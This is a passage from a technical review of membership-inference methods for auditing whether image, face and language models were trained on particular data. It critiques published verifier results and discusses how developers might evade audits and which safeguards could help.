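| GTSRB | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.56 to 0.65 |
| CASIA WebFace | 0.59 to 0.63 |

On faces, the verifier's accuracy fell from around 0.9 in the first study to around 0.6 in the later one. The source of the non-members changed between the studies, but so did the models. The first study used competitive published models, while the later one used models from quick experiments that identified only 10% to 31% of the test faces correctly. These models may have memorized little because they had learned little. The verifiers also differed, although the later one received two layers at once, which should have given it an advantage.

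Öztürk and Marcel, who drew members and non-members from one photo collection, found that the trace training leaves in a face recognition model weakens as the number of people in the training set grows. CASIA WebFace has far fewer people than MS1Mv3 or Glint360K, so its members should have been easier to detect, not harder. Öztürk and Marcel's AUC of 0.65 for a model trained on 100,000 people, roughly the size of MS1Mv3, is also much closer to the later result than to the earlier one. The comparison is only approximate because they used simple measures of the embeddings instead of a trained verifier and tested for people instead of single pictures.

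The later figures may still understate what Passive MINT can do. DeAlcala and colleagues used activations from early layers because those had worked best in the face study. If that advantage came from the databases, they picked the wrong layers. On GTSRB, Mancera and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 with a late layer, compared with about 0.60 for DeAlcala and colleagues, though in their main experiments they showed the classifier each picture up to 5,000 times.

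These results make it likely that the database accounts for most of the accuracy in the original face study. That would also explain why 500 members were enough, since it takes few examples to learn how one collection looks. An auditor should expect accuracy of perhaps 0.6 from a verifier trained after the fact on an ordinary image model, and more if the developer trained the model for a very long time.

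Even then, the verifier may add little to simpler tests. Mancera and colleagues compared theirs with a plain loss threshold, using the same datasets.

| Balanced accuracy (Mancera and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.647 | 0.772 | 0.797 |
| Verifier | 0.649 | 0.745 | 0.819 |

A loss threshold needs only the model's probabilities, the right answers and a way to set the threshold, not labelled activations or a second network. A verifier is more useful for a deployed face recognition model, because the auditor can't measure the model's loss.

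### How a biased verifier would treat a photographer

Suppose a fair verifier flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members. Of Peverill-Conti's 700 pictures, it should flag about 420 if the developer used them all and about 280 if the developer used none, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart.

Suppose the developer collected its training pictures from Flickr, and the auditor used passport-style portraits as the external data. The verifier may have partly learned to recognize Flickr pictures. If that raises its false positive rate on his portraits from 40% to 60%, it will flag about 420 of them even if the developer used none. Testing more of his pictures would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

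The best protection is external data from the same source as the members. Many developers set aside records at random before training, to measure how well the model works, and those records are suitable if the developer can show that it really kept them out. The auditor can run two further checks without the developer's help:

- Train a classifier on the pictures alone, without the audited model. If it separates members from non-members about as well as the verifier does, the two groups differ in ways that have nothing to do with training.
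- Run the same pictures through another model that trained on neither group, and train a new verifier on its activations. Its accuracy should be close to 50%.

*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) describes a classifier meant to identify the subject area of a model's fine-tuning data. The classifier was right every time in a pilot test, but when the researchers shuffled the labels as a control, they found that it was recognizing datasets it had already seen. They then tested it only on datasets it had not seen, and its accuracy was 0.42 to 0.64.

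### Training choices that change the trace

A developer's training choices can make its training data easier or harder to detect. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Factors Impacting Membership Inference* tested several such choices on AdaFace, a face recognition model trained on MS1Mv3. The non-members again came from other databases, so the absolute accuracies are probably too high, and the differences between training runs are more informative.

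The clearest result concerns repetition. The researchers divided MS1Mv3 into quarters and showed the model each quarter's pictures 1, 10, 20 or 30 times per epoch. They then trained a perceptron verifier for each quarter.

| Verifier input (*A Comprehensive Analysis*) | 1 time | 10 times | 20 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer nearest the input | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Layer nearest the output | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
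| Final output | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| All four layers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

All four quarters come from the same database, so differences between databases cannot explain why accuracy rises from left to right in the late layers. Those layers carry a trace of training that gets stronger with repetition. The early layer's accuracy stayed the same even when the model had seen the pictures thirty times as often, as would be expected if it reflected the look of the database rather than memorization.

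Repetition also improved face recognition, from 96.3% to 98.2%, but the extra passes made each epoch about 15 times as long. A developer could use repetition to hide data, by training on unauthorized pictures once per epoch and on everything else more often. The developer could also give the auditor a sample of heavily repeated pictures. A verifier trained on that sample would learn to recognize a strong trace and would probably miss pictures that the developer had used only occasionally in training.

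Other choices had smaller or less certain effects:

- Dropout switches off random units during training to discourage memorization. Without it, the accuracy of a verifier using all four layers rose from 0.84 to 0.87, and face recognition hardly changed. But the gain was confined to the two earliest layers. In the fairer CIFAR-10 test by Mancera and colleagues, removing dropout lowered the AUC from 0.66 to 0.62.
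- Batch size is the number of pictures the model processes before each change to its weights. Reducing it from 256 to 8 lowered the verifier's accuracy to 0.79, and face recognition fell to 78.6%.
- Three common loss functions for face recognition gave 0.81 to 0.84. Most of the variation was again in the early layers.

The paper suggests that a regulator could require training methods that make audits easier, such as leaving out dropout. The evidence on dropout is too weak to support such a rule. There is better support for requiring a minimum number of passes through every record, though this would take more computing time and reduce privacy, because attackers can learn more from a model that has memorized more.

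Mancera and colleagues found a similar effect of longer training. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of epochs from 150 to 5,000 raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.72. The kind of picture mattered more. With 5,000 epochs, the AUC was 0.60 for the hardest class and 0.86 for cats, even though every class had the same number of pictures. An auditor therefore can't apply an error rate measured on one kind of picture to another.

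### Using gradients

A gradient shows how training on a record would change each weight. For a classifier with the usual loss, every gradient starts from an error signal for each class, and for the right class this is

error signal = *q* − 1,

where *q* is the probability the model gives to that class. If *q* is 0.999 for a memorized record and 0.7 for a new one, the signals are −0.001 and −0.3. The new record would pull on the weights about 300 times as hard. Gradients therefore contain the information in the loss, and they also show which weights the record would change.

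In *gMINT*, DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers on these updates, which they call Weight Modifiers. They tested several ways of processing the updates on various image models and four benchmark datasets, and report near-perfect detection, with 100% in most cases. Before repeating this, an auditor should check, as with activations, whether the non-members came from the same dataset as the members and how often the model had seen each member. A perfect score would mean little if the members and non-members came from different collections, as the CIFAR-100 experiment shows.

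Theory gives an independent reason to think that gradients help. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* shows that the best possible membership test needs access to the model's internals when the model was trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method. Earlier theory held that the loss was enough. A particular verifier may still not find the extra information. Rezaei and Liu tried gradients on image classifiers and gained little over using the outputs.

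*ImpMIA* (2025) uses gradients without training reference models. It relies on a theoretical result that the weights *w* of certain networks end up close to a weighted sum of the gradients *g*ᵢ of their training records:

*w* ≈ Σ λᵢ*g*ᵢ.

The auditor looks for the candidate records that contribute most to this sum. The paper also shows that tests based on reference models perform significantly worse when the auditor doesn't know the training settings or the proportion of members, or when the non-members come from a different distribution.

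Gradients require much more access than activations. The auditor needs the weights, or a developer willing to compute gradients on request, and must also know the loss function and the correct label for each record. This is a serious obstacle for face recognition models, which are trained with a final layer that assigns each picture to one of the people in the training set. Developers normally remove that layer before release, and a picture of someone outside the training set has no correct label in it.

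The gradients also take up a lot of storage. A model with 110 million parameters has 110 million gradients per record, or 440 megabytes at four bytes each, so auditors usually keep the gradients from only a few layers. Computing the gradients is less of a problem. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) describes a set-up that handles models with up to 8 billion parameters on a single graphics processor, at high enough precision to keep the gradients accurate.

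### Text classifiers

Mancera, DeAlcala and colleagues (2025), in *Is My Text in Your AI Model?*, used gradients to detect training data in language models that sort text into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. They trained seven models on each of six datasets, using 65% of the texts for training (members) and holding out the rest (non-members). The verifier was a perceptron with three hidden layers. The table gives the range of AUCs over the six datasets for four of the seven models.

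| Audited model and number of parameters (Mancera and colleagues) | 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members | 750 of each |
|---|---|---|
| BLSTM, 13 million | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.71 to 0.81 |
| DistilBERT, 66 million | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.75 to 0.94 |
| BERT, 110 million | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.74 to 1.00 |
| XLNet-Large, 340 million | 1.00 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

This is better evidence than the original face study, because members and non-members came from the same dataset. The earlier kind of verifier, which uses activations, had an average AUC between 0.49 and 0.52 on these texts, which is about chance. It should have scored higher if the two groups of texts had differed in some obvious way.

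In another test, Mancera and colleagues added non-members from the other five datasets, and results generally improved. With 750 of each, the AUC for DistilBERT on a set of news articles rose from 0.83 to 0.99. They consider this test closer to real conditions and attribute the improvement to the different context of the added texts. But a verifier could do well on this test by telling news from tweets, which wouldn't show that it can identify which news articles the developer used.

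The results are hard to apply for two reasons. The paper doesn't compare the verifier with a plain loss threshold, so it doesn't show how much the gradients add. It also says in one place that the verifier used gradients from the first two layers and in another that it used the last three, and an auditor would need to know which is right.

The main limitation is that the models tested were small classifiers that saw every text 50 times, while a developer pretraining a large language model may use most texts only once or a few times. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested existing membership tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters and attributed the poor results partly to the combination of a very large dataset and few passes over it. Mancera and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to audit, because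 the larger ones they tested were, but they kept the number of passes fixed. The novelist can't try the method on a commercial model, because the developer would have to provide the gradients.

### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning is a more promising target, because it often involves a small dataset and several passes. A common way to do it cheaply is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The developer leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds:

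new weights = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many.

*Auditing Training Data in Domain-adapted LLMs* (Mancera, DeAlcala and colleagues, 2026) presents LoRA-MINT, which tests whether a developer used a text to adapt a model to a domain. It uses perplexity, so the auditor needs token probabilities but no gradients. In experiments on four models and three datasets, its precision was between 0.77 and 0.92, better than the existing tests in the comparison.

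Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends on what fraction of the tested texts were members. If half were members, a precision of 0.92 means that the test flagged members about 11.5 times as often as non-members. If only one text in a hundred were a member, only about 10% of the same test's flags would be correct. For a test with a precision of 0.77 when half the texts are members, the figure would drop to about 3%.

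An authority could use this test to check whether the company that adapted a general-purpose model to rank job applicants had trained it on a particular set of CVs. Low perplexity alone would not prove that it had, because some CVs are easy to predict and others may have been in the original model's training data. If the authority can also query the original model, it can measure how much the adaptation lowered the perplexity of each CV and compare that with the change for similar CVs that the company received but did not use for training.

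## Training the verifier together with the model

A verifier trained after the model has to rely on whatever trace training left, which is often faint in a model that generalizes well. In Active MINT, which DeAlcala and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, the developer deliberately strengthens this trace by training the audited model and the verifier as one network. For each picture, the network outputs its usual answer, such as "cat", and a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the picture is to be a member of the training set. An auditor checking a disputed photograph needs only the second output.

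The idea reverses an older defence against membership inference. Nasr and colleagues trained a model to do its task while its outputs revealed as little as possible about which records it was trained on. DeAlcala and colleagues, who cite this work as a partial inspiration, train the model so that it reveals more about its training records.

### One network with two branches

1. The developer collects the training data and a set of external data of the same kind.
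2. The developer chooses where to split the network. The layers before the split are shared, and after it come a task branch and a verifier branch.
3. Every batch mixes training records with external records.
4. Training records pass through the shared layers and then through both branches, so each one produces an answer to the task and a membership estimate.
5. External records pass through the shared layers and then through the verifier branch only.
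6. The developer adds the losses of the two branches together and updates all the weights at once.

The verifier branch receives activations from two points in the network. In the convolutional designs, each set of activations passes through its own convolutional layers, and pooling then reduces each channel to a single number. The branch joins the two resulting lists of numbers, and two more layers turn them into the membership estimate.

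The method is "active" because the verifier's loss also changes the shared layers. If the developer blocked that effect, the verifier would again have to detect a trace left by the task alone.

DeAlcala and colleagues define external data as data not available to train the audited model, but the external records help to set the weights of the shared layers, which are part of that model. A photographer whose portraits were in the external set could fairly say that the developer had used them in training, even though the verifier learns to label them as non-members. A developer that uses Active MINT therefore needs permission for both the training set and the external set, and an exclusion claim should cover both.

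### The combined loss

Training reduces the sum

loss = λ₁ × *L*(task) / ‖*L*(task)‖ + λ₂ × *L*(verifier) / ‖*L*(verifier)‖ + *R*(weights).

*L*(task) is the usual loss for the model's task, computed only on training records. *L*(verifier) is the same cross-entropy loss used to train a verifier after the model has been trained, and it is computed on both kinds of record. Dividing each loss by its norm brings the two into the same range, and λ₁ and λ₂ then set how much each one counts. *R* penalizes the squares of all the weights in the combined network to discourage overfitting.

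The paper doesn't define the norm. If it were the current size of the loss, each fraction would always equal 1 and training could not reduce it. A developer copying the method would have to treat the norm as a constant when computing gradients, or use something like a running average.

DeAlcala and colleagues publish full settings for two of their experiments.

| Setting (DeAlcala and colleagues) | ResNet50 on MNIST | Xception on Tiny ImageNet |
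|---|---|---|
| Verifier's weight relative to the task's (λ₂/λ₁) | 10 | 10,000 |
| Activations the verifier receives | 7 × 7 grids, 64 and 128 channels | 16 × 16 grids, 728 channels each |
| Convolutional layers for each set of grids | One, with 256 filters | Two, with 1,024 and 2,048 filters |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Strength of the penalty *R* | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Length of training | About 50 epochs | About 100 epochs |

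Suppose both losses are 0.5 after division by their norms, and λ₁ is 1. With a ratio of 10, cutting the verifier's loss by 1% lowers the total loss by 0.05, as much as cutting the task's loss by 10%. With a ratio of 10,000, the same 1% cut lowers the total loss by 50, a hundred times as much as eliminating the task's loss.

A model trained with the second ratio can still do its task, likely in part because the layers in the task branch receive gradients only from the task. Optimizers such as Adam, which the group used for its earlier verifiers, also rescale the updates to each weight, so a small λ₁ would hardly slow training in those layers. In the shared layers, the verifier's gradients would dominate, and the task branch would have to work from activations that suit the verifier.

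DeAlcala and colleagues attribute the difference between the ratios to task difficulty, since sorting digits is easier than sorting photographs into 200 classes. They don't give a rule for choosing the ratio.

### Why the two aims conflict

A verifier can only work if the model handles members differently from new records, which is the opposite of generalizing well. The conflict has a simple mathematical form. Let δ be the largest difference, for any event, between its probability for a member's activations and its probability for a non-member's. On equal numbers of members and non-members that the verifier has not seen before,

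accuracy of the verifier ≤ (1 + δ)/2.

An accuracy of 0.66 requires a δ of at least 0.32, and an accuracy of 0.86 requires a δ of at least 0.72. To reach 0.86, the shared layers have to produce very different activations for members than for new pictures. But the task branch trains only on members' activations, and in use it receives mostly activations from new pictures.

The damage depends on whether the task branch can learn to ignore the difference. An early split leaves many layers to do this, while a late one leaves few, and by then the verifier has shaped nearly the whole network. DeAlcala and colleagues tried three placements for the verifier's inputs. The entry placement takes them from the last two layers of the first convolutional block, the middle placement from two intermediate blocks, and the output placement from the last two layers of the last block. The table gives averages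 over the six network designs they tested, calculated from their results.

| Detection / task accuracy (averages from DeAlcala and colleagues) | Model trained alone | Entry | Middle | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | – / 0.98 | 0.83 / 0.97 | 0.83 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | – / 0.54 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.51 | 0.85 / 0.42 |
| GTSRB | – / 0.97 | 0.86 / 0.96 | 0.85 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.92 |
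| Tiny ImageNet | – / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.19 | 0.85 / 0.18 | 0.80 / 0.16 |

As predicted, task accuracy falls on all four datasets as the split moves towards the output, sometimes severely. On CIFAR-10, Xception got 66% of test pictures right when trained alone, 64% with the entry placement and 46% with the output placement. DenseNet121 never lost more than four points.

The evidence from detection is weaker. Detection was lowest on average with the output placement, but only by a few points, and on CIFAR-10 it was highest with that placement for two of the six designs. The grids near the output are also usually smaller, so the verifier may have had less information there.

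Mancera and colleagues found that when a model is trained without the verifier, the verifier's accuracy depends on which layer supplies its input. In Active MINT, the verifier's loss creates a trace wherever the developer attaches the verifier's branch, so an early layer works at least as well as a late one. DeAlcala and colleagues used the entry placement for their main comparison because it reduces task performance the least.

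### Detection and task accuracy on five datasets

DeAlcala and colleagues ran the main comparison on the five datasets, from MNIST to CASIA WebFace, that they also used for verifiers trained after the fact, with the same split into training and external halves. The six model designs are five convolutional networks (MobileNet, ResNet50, ResNet100, DenseNet121 and Xception) and the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. For each of the 30 combinations of dataset and design, they compared joint training with the same design trained alone on the same half and given a verifier afterwards.

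On CIFAR-10, this gave ResNet50 25,000 training images and 25,000 external ones. Trained alone, the network classified 55% of the 10,000 test images correctly, and the verifier fitted afterwards was 66% accurate. Joint training raised the verifier's accuracy to 86% but lowered the network's to 53%.

| Dataset and design (DeAlcala and colleagues) | Detection, verifier trained afterwards | Detection, joint training | Task accuracy, trained alone | Task accuracy, joint training |
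|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| GTSRB, DenseNet121 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GTSRB, ViT | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Xception | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| CASIA WebFace, MobileNet | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| CASIA WebFace, ViT | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Joint training improved detection in all 30 combinations, by between 17 and 34 points. The abstract's claim that Active MINT detects training data with "over 80% accuracy" is close to right. Accuracy averaged 0.84. It was above 0.80 in 23 combinations, 0.80 after rounding in six, and below 0.80 in one, the face recognition model with ViT. The paper's conclusion calls the figure precision, but the tables report accuracy, which is a weaker guide to how far to trust a flag.

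DeAlcala and colleagues describe the loss of task accuracy as very small. That is fair for most combinations, since nine lost nothing, eleven lost one point, and the average loss was about 1.5 points. But no model improved, and a few did much worse. On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet50 fell from 17% to 12%, losing more than a quarter of its correct answers, and ResNet100 fell from 17% to 11%. ViT on traffic signs fell from 96% to 91%, which more than doubled its mistakes and would matter to a carmaker. The researchers accept that some developers could not tolerate even a slight loss, and suggest that those developers share fewer layers or train the verifier afterwards.

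Many of the audited models were also poor. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10% right, ViT got 20% and ResNet50 got 55%. Mancera and colleagues reached 87% on the same dataset with a network of only six convolutional layers, though they trained it on 38,400 images instead of 25,000. A weak model has less accuracy to lose when it is trained for a second objective, so a competitive model could lose more. The best evidence against this is the traffic sign result, where DenseNet121 kept its 99% accuracy while the verifier reached 0.85. However, traffic signs are an easy task, and nobody has published a similar result for a strong model on a hard task.

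The tables give one figure for each combination and do not show how much results vary across repeated training runs. A one-point difference between two models may therefore be due to chance.

### Comparison with other tests

The verifier trained afterwards is a weak baseline for some of these datasets. DeAlcala and colleagues also report results for five membership inference attacks on ResNet50. On CIFAR-10, the best attack reached 0.65, far below the 0.86 of Active MINT. On the traffic signs, the simplest test, a loss threshold, reached 0.79, while the verifier trained afterwards reached 0.61 and joint training reached 0.86. Joint training therefore gains 25 points over the verifier trained afterwards but only 7 over the loss threshold. DeAlcala and colleagues warn that the conditions of the attacks differ from their own, so these comparisons are only a rough guide.

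Their comparison also leaves out gMINT, the gradient-based test for which DeAlcala and colleagues report near-perfect detection. If that result held for non-members from the same source as the members, a developer willing to give the auditor gradients would have no reason to train a verifier together with the model. Active MINT would still expose less, since the auditor sees only one number for each record.

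For an accusation, the main gap in the results is the false positive rate, which the paper doesn't report separately. If the test used equal numbers of members and non-members, an accuracy of 0.86 is compatible with any false positive rate from 0 to 28%:

- With a false positive rate of 0%, the verifier would find 72% of members, and every flag would be correct.
- With a false positive rate of 28%, it would find all members, but if one record in a hundred were a member, only about 3.5% of its flags would be correct.

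A developer can move along this range by changing the threshold, but the trade-off may be poor. An auditor should ask for the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or less.

### Which records tested the verifier

DeAlcala and colleagues write that they calculated all their results on the "evaluation subsets" of the datasets, with no overlap between training and evaluation data. This is normal practice for measuring task accuracy, but it can't fully describe the detection tests, which also need members (pictures used in training). Those members must have come from the training data, and the paper doesn't explain how DeAlcala and colleagues chose them.

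At least three arrangements are possible, and they measure different things.

| Members in the test | Non-members in the test | What the accuracy would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures that went through the task branch only | New pictures | Whether learning the task leaves a trace that the verifier can find |
| Training pictures that went through both branches | New pictures | What an auditor could expect in a real dispute |
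| Training pictures that went through both branches | External pictures from the training run | How well the network remembers the labels it trained on |

In their first face study, DeAlcala and colleagues trained the verifier on some of the audited model's training records and set aside 26,500 others for the test. To do the same in joint training, the developer would have to send some training records through the task branch only. In the published description of Active MINT, all training records go through both branches, and no exception is mentioned.

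The choice matters because a large network can memorize arbitrary labels. If the developer splits a dataset at random, a new picture resembles the external half as much as the training half. A verifier branch that memorized the label of every picture in both halves and guessed on all others would score 100% in the third arrangement, 75% in the second and 50% in the first. In a real audit, its output would be nearly worthless as evidence that a picture was used in training, because it would flag half of all new pictures.

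The reported accuracies of 0.76 to 0.89 don't show which arrangement DeAlcala and colleagues used. Verifiers trained afterwards scored only 0.51 to 0.54 on MNIST. A verifier tested on its own training records would usually do better than that, so the researchers probably tested those verifiers on other records. They may have tested the joint verifiers the same way, but the evidence for this is weak. Anyone who plans to rely on the figures should check how the researchers' released code builds the test set.

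An auditor who can influence a new training run can avoid the problem by having the developer set aside four groups of records at random before training begins:

- **A:** members that go through both branches
- **B:** members that go through the task branch only
- **C:** external records that go through the verifier branch
- **D:** records that the developer doesn't use at all

The share of group D that the verifier flags estimates its false positive rate in a dispute, and the share of group A estimates its true positive rate. If the verifier flags many more records in D than in C, it has memorized the external data. If it flags B no more often than D, it recognizes the records that the developer labelled as members but not the effect of training on the task, so its output is only as reliable as those labels. With 1,000 records in each group, the sampling error on each share is at most about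 3 percentage points either way at 95% confidence.

For faces, group D should include some portraits of people who appear nowhere in the training data. DeAlcala and colleagues measured face recognition on the same 10,575 people that the model trained on, so the two halves of CASIA WebFace probably contain different pictures of the same people. That is a fair test of whether the developer used a particular portrait of someone whose other pictures it also had, but it doesn't measure how often the verifier would flag portraits of people the model never trained on.

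### What joint training costs the developer

The developer has to decide on Active MINT before training begins. DeAlcala and colleagues trained their face recognition models from scratch and did not try attaching a verifier to a finished model and training both a little further. On the present evidence, a developer who wants to make an existing model auditable this way would have to retrain it.

Each training run also takes more computation. Let *s* be the share of the audited model's computation that happens in the shared layers, and *v* the computation of the verifier branch as a fraction of the whole audited model's. With one external record for every training record,

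cost relative to ordinary training = 1 + *s* + 2*v*.

With *s* = 0.1 and a small branch with *v* = 0.2, training takes 1.5 times as much computation. If the branch needs as much computation as the model itself, training takes 3.1 times as much. Both cases look realistic. Based on the published settings, the convolutional layers of the MNIST verifier have about 440,000 weights, 2% as many as a standard ResNet50. Those of the Tiny ImageNet verifier have about 51 million, more than twice as many as a standard Xception network.

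Finding good settings adds to the cost of training. The two published ratios differ by a factor of a thousand, and the developer must also choose the placement, the size of the branch, the learning rate and the strength of the penalty. Trying five ratios with two placements would take ten runs, which is affordable for a small image classifier but not for a model that costs millions to train once. DeAlcala and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce interference between the two aims, such as training methods that search for updates that serve both, but they leave these to future work.

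The need for external data may be the method's largest drawback. In the experiments, the researchers set aside half of each dataset as external data and trained the model on the other half. The reported losses in task accuracy don't include the effect of this, because the model trained without the verifier also used only half. A developer who would otherwise have trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures loses two points from joint training, plus whatever accuracy the other 25,000 pictures would have added, which the paper doesn't measure.

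The two sets don't have to be the same size. A developer could keep back a tenth of the data and repeat it more often, but that would make it easier for the network to memorize the external records individually. Nobody seems to have tested how much this would weaken detection.

Using pictures from another source as external data would be easier, but the shared layers would then learn features that help the verifier tell the sources apart. Gomez writes in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP* that almost all recent tests on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, took members from one web collection and non-members from another. The reported success was near perfect, but Gomez argues that the tests measured differences between the collections. A developer could make the same mistake in joint training without noticing, because both of the network's losses would look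 excellent.

Joint training also weakens privacy, because anyone who can query the verifier can use it as well as an auditor can. If the model was trained on medical scans from a study, an insurer holding someone's scan could use the verifier to find out whether that person was a patient in the study. Restricting access to the verifier's output helps, but if the developer releases the weights, the shared layers still contain the strengthened trace, and an outsider could train a new verifier on those layers' activations.

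### Replications and language models

No one appears to have independently replicated Active MINT or built a version for a language model. The largest dataset in the experiments was CASIA WebFace, with about 250,000 pictures in each half. The face recognition models in the group's first study were trained on 5 million and 17 million pictures.

*On Active Privacy Auditing in Supervised Fine-tuning for White-Box Language Models* (Sun, Wu and Zhang, 2024) presents PARSING, the most similar method for language models. The auditor takes part in fine-tuning and can examine the model after every pass through the data. The auditor labels some of the fine-tuning texts as members, collects non-members from the same distribution, and trains a verifier on the model's activations, losses and gradients. The verifier's loss never changes the language model, so PARSING does not reduce the model's accuracy,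 but it also does not strengthen the trace that the training data leaves.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on eight text datasets. The verifier's balanced accuracy reached 0.68 to 0.77, only 1 to 6 points higher than a simple test based on the loss. At a false positive rate of 10%, it found 26% to 41% of members. These are the best values from any point in fine-tuning, so an auditor who saw only the finished model would probably do somewhat worse. On sentences from medical abstracts, for example, accuracy was about 0.55 after one pass, then rose to a peak and slowly declined over the rest of the 40 passes.

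Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with methods that train different numbers of weights. Prefix tuning trains a short sequence of extra inputs, and (IA)³ trains only factors that scale the activations.

| Fine-tuning method (Sun and colleagues) | Weights trained | Medical abstracts | Restaurant and shop reviews | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 6.7 billion | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
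| LoRA | 33.6 million | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Prefix tuning | 5.3 million | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| (IA)³ | 0.6 million | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Detection gets harder as the number of trained weights falls. This is a problem for audits because developers often save money by using LoRA and similar methods, which train few weights. Joint training might correct this weakness, since the developer could train those weights to keep a trace of the data.

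Pretraining would be much harder, partly because of the amount the model would have to remember. Suppose coin flips decide which of *N* records go into the training data, and a test then identifies members and non-members with an error rate *e*. The model's weights must contain at least

*N* × (1 − *H*(*e*)) bits, where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*),

of information about how the coins fell. For an error rate of 14%, this is about 0.42 bits per record. For the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10's two halves it comes to 21,000 bits, or less than 3 kilobytes, which is nothing for a network with millions of weights. For a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens in documents of 1,000 tokens, with as much external text again, it comes to about 8 billion bits, or a gigabyte. A very large model has room for that, but the developer would be using it to store which documents were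 in the training data instead of anything useful to customers. The developer would also have to find another 10 trillion tokens of matching text and not train the task on them.

Fine-tuning is a more realistic place to start. A company that adapts a general-purpose model to rank job applicants may have 20,000 CVs. It could hold out some of them as external data and train a verifier branch alongside its LoRA matrices. The extra run would be cheap, and the trained weights would need to store only a few thousand bits about membership. The company would have to measure whether the ranking got worse, and by how much.

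## Checking how a jointly trained verifier was made

In Active MINT, the verifier learns from labels that the developer supplies. A developer who wants to hide a photographer's portrait can do so in several ways:

- Send the portrait through the task branch only, so that the verifier never learns about it.
- Train the task on the portrait and also put it in the external set, so that the verifier learns to call it a non-member.
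- Train both branches honestly on other data and add the portrait in a later round of training.

DeAlcala and colleagues measured how well the verifier separates declared training data from declared external data. They had no training data to conceal, so their accuracy figures don't measure how the verifier treats undeclared records.

### An experiment on undeclared records

The previous section's test with four random groups would show this, because one group, the undeclared records, is used to train the task but never passes through the verifier branch. Researchers could add a fifth group of records that are used to train the task but labelled as non-members, and compare how often the verifier flags each group.

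Suppose the verifier flags 86% of declared members and 14% of unused records. If it flags close to 86% of the records that were used in training but not declared, it detects training itself and could support an exclusion claim, but if it flags only about 14% of them, it is just reproducing the developer's labels.

The answer is probably somewhere in between. Verifiers trained after the model, which also rely on the trace left by the task, were only about 60% accurate on most datasets. At that accuracy, a verifier flags members at a rate 20 percentage points higher than non-members. A joint verifier that did no better would flag roughly a third of the undeclared records.

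Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The closest work is *Robust Membership Encoding*, in which Song and Shokri (2019) trained image classifiers jointly with a verifier, which they call a discriminator. The classifier learned its task from all the training records, but the discriminator learned to label a random 20% of them members and the other 80% non-members. One CIFAR-10 classifier reached 89.7% accuracy, half a percentage point lower than without the discriminator. The discriminator separated the chosen 20% from new images with an AUC of 0.98.

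Plots of the activations show the other 80% clearly separated from the chosen records, even though the classifier had learned both groups equally well. A developer can therefore train a model fully on a picture and train the verifier to report that the picture wasn't used. But a dishonest developer would probably hide only a few records. When Song and Shokri raised the chosen share to 70%, leaving 30% hidden, the AUC fell to 0.77, and they didn't test hiding a smaller share. They also gave the discriminator a label for every training record, so their results don't show what happens with records it wasn't given.

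### Signed training logs

In a single paragraph, DeAlcala and colleagues suggest three safeguards against a dishonest developer, but they give no test results or cost estimates. One safeguard is a script that logs each training step, including the losses and parameters, and signs the log with keys that the auditor controls. The script could also upload the log to a remote server during training.

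A valid signature shows that nobody changed an entry after the script signed it, and live uploads show when each entry existed. But if the key is stored on the developer's machine, the developer can probably extract it and sign anything. It is safer for the auditor's server to sign entries as they arrive. Even then, the developer could feed the script false figures, or log an honest run and sell a model from a different one.

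The proposed log also leaves out which records were in each batch, so even an accurate log would not show whether the developer used the portrait. The script should log a commitment to each batch and its membership labels.

Logging takes little storage if the script saves fingerprints instead of full weights. A ResNet50 has about 25.6 million weights, or 102 megabytes at four bytes each, so saving them at each of 10,000 steps would take about a terabyte. Saving a 32-byte fingerprint at each step would take 320 kilobytes, but the auditor could use the fingerprints only to check weights that the developer produces later.

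### Sealed containers

The developer could also pack the model, the training code and the data into a Docker container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The auditor would then check the container's hash.

A matching hash shows that the package is the one the two sides agreed on, but not that the developer ran it or that it produced the model on sale. The code could also download more data while running, and a package with false labels still has a valid hash.

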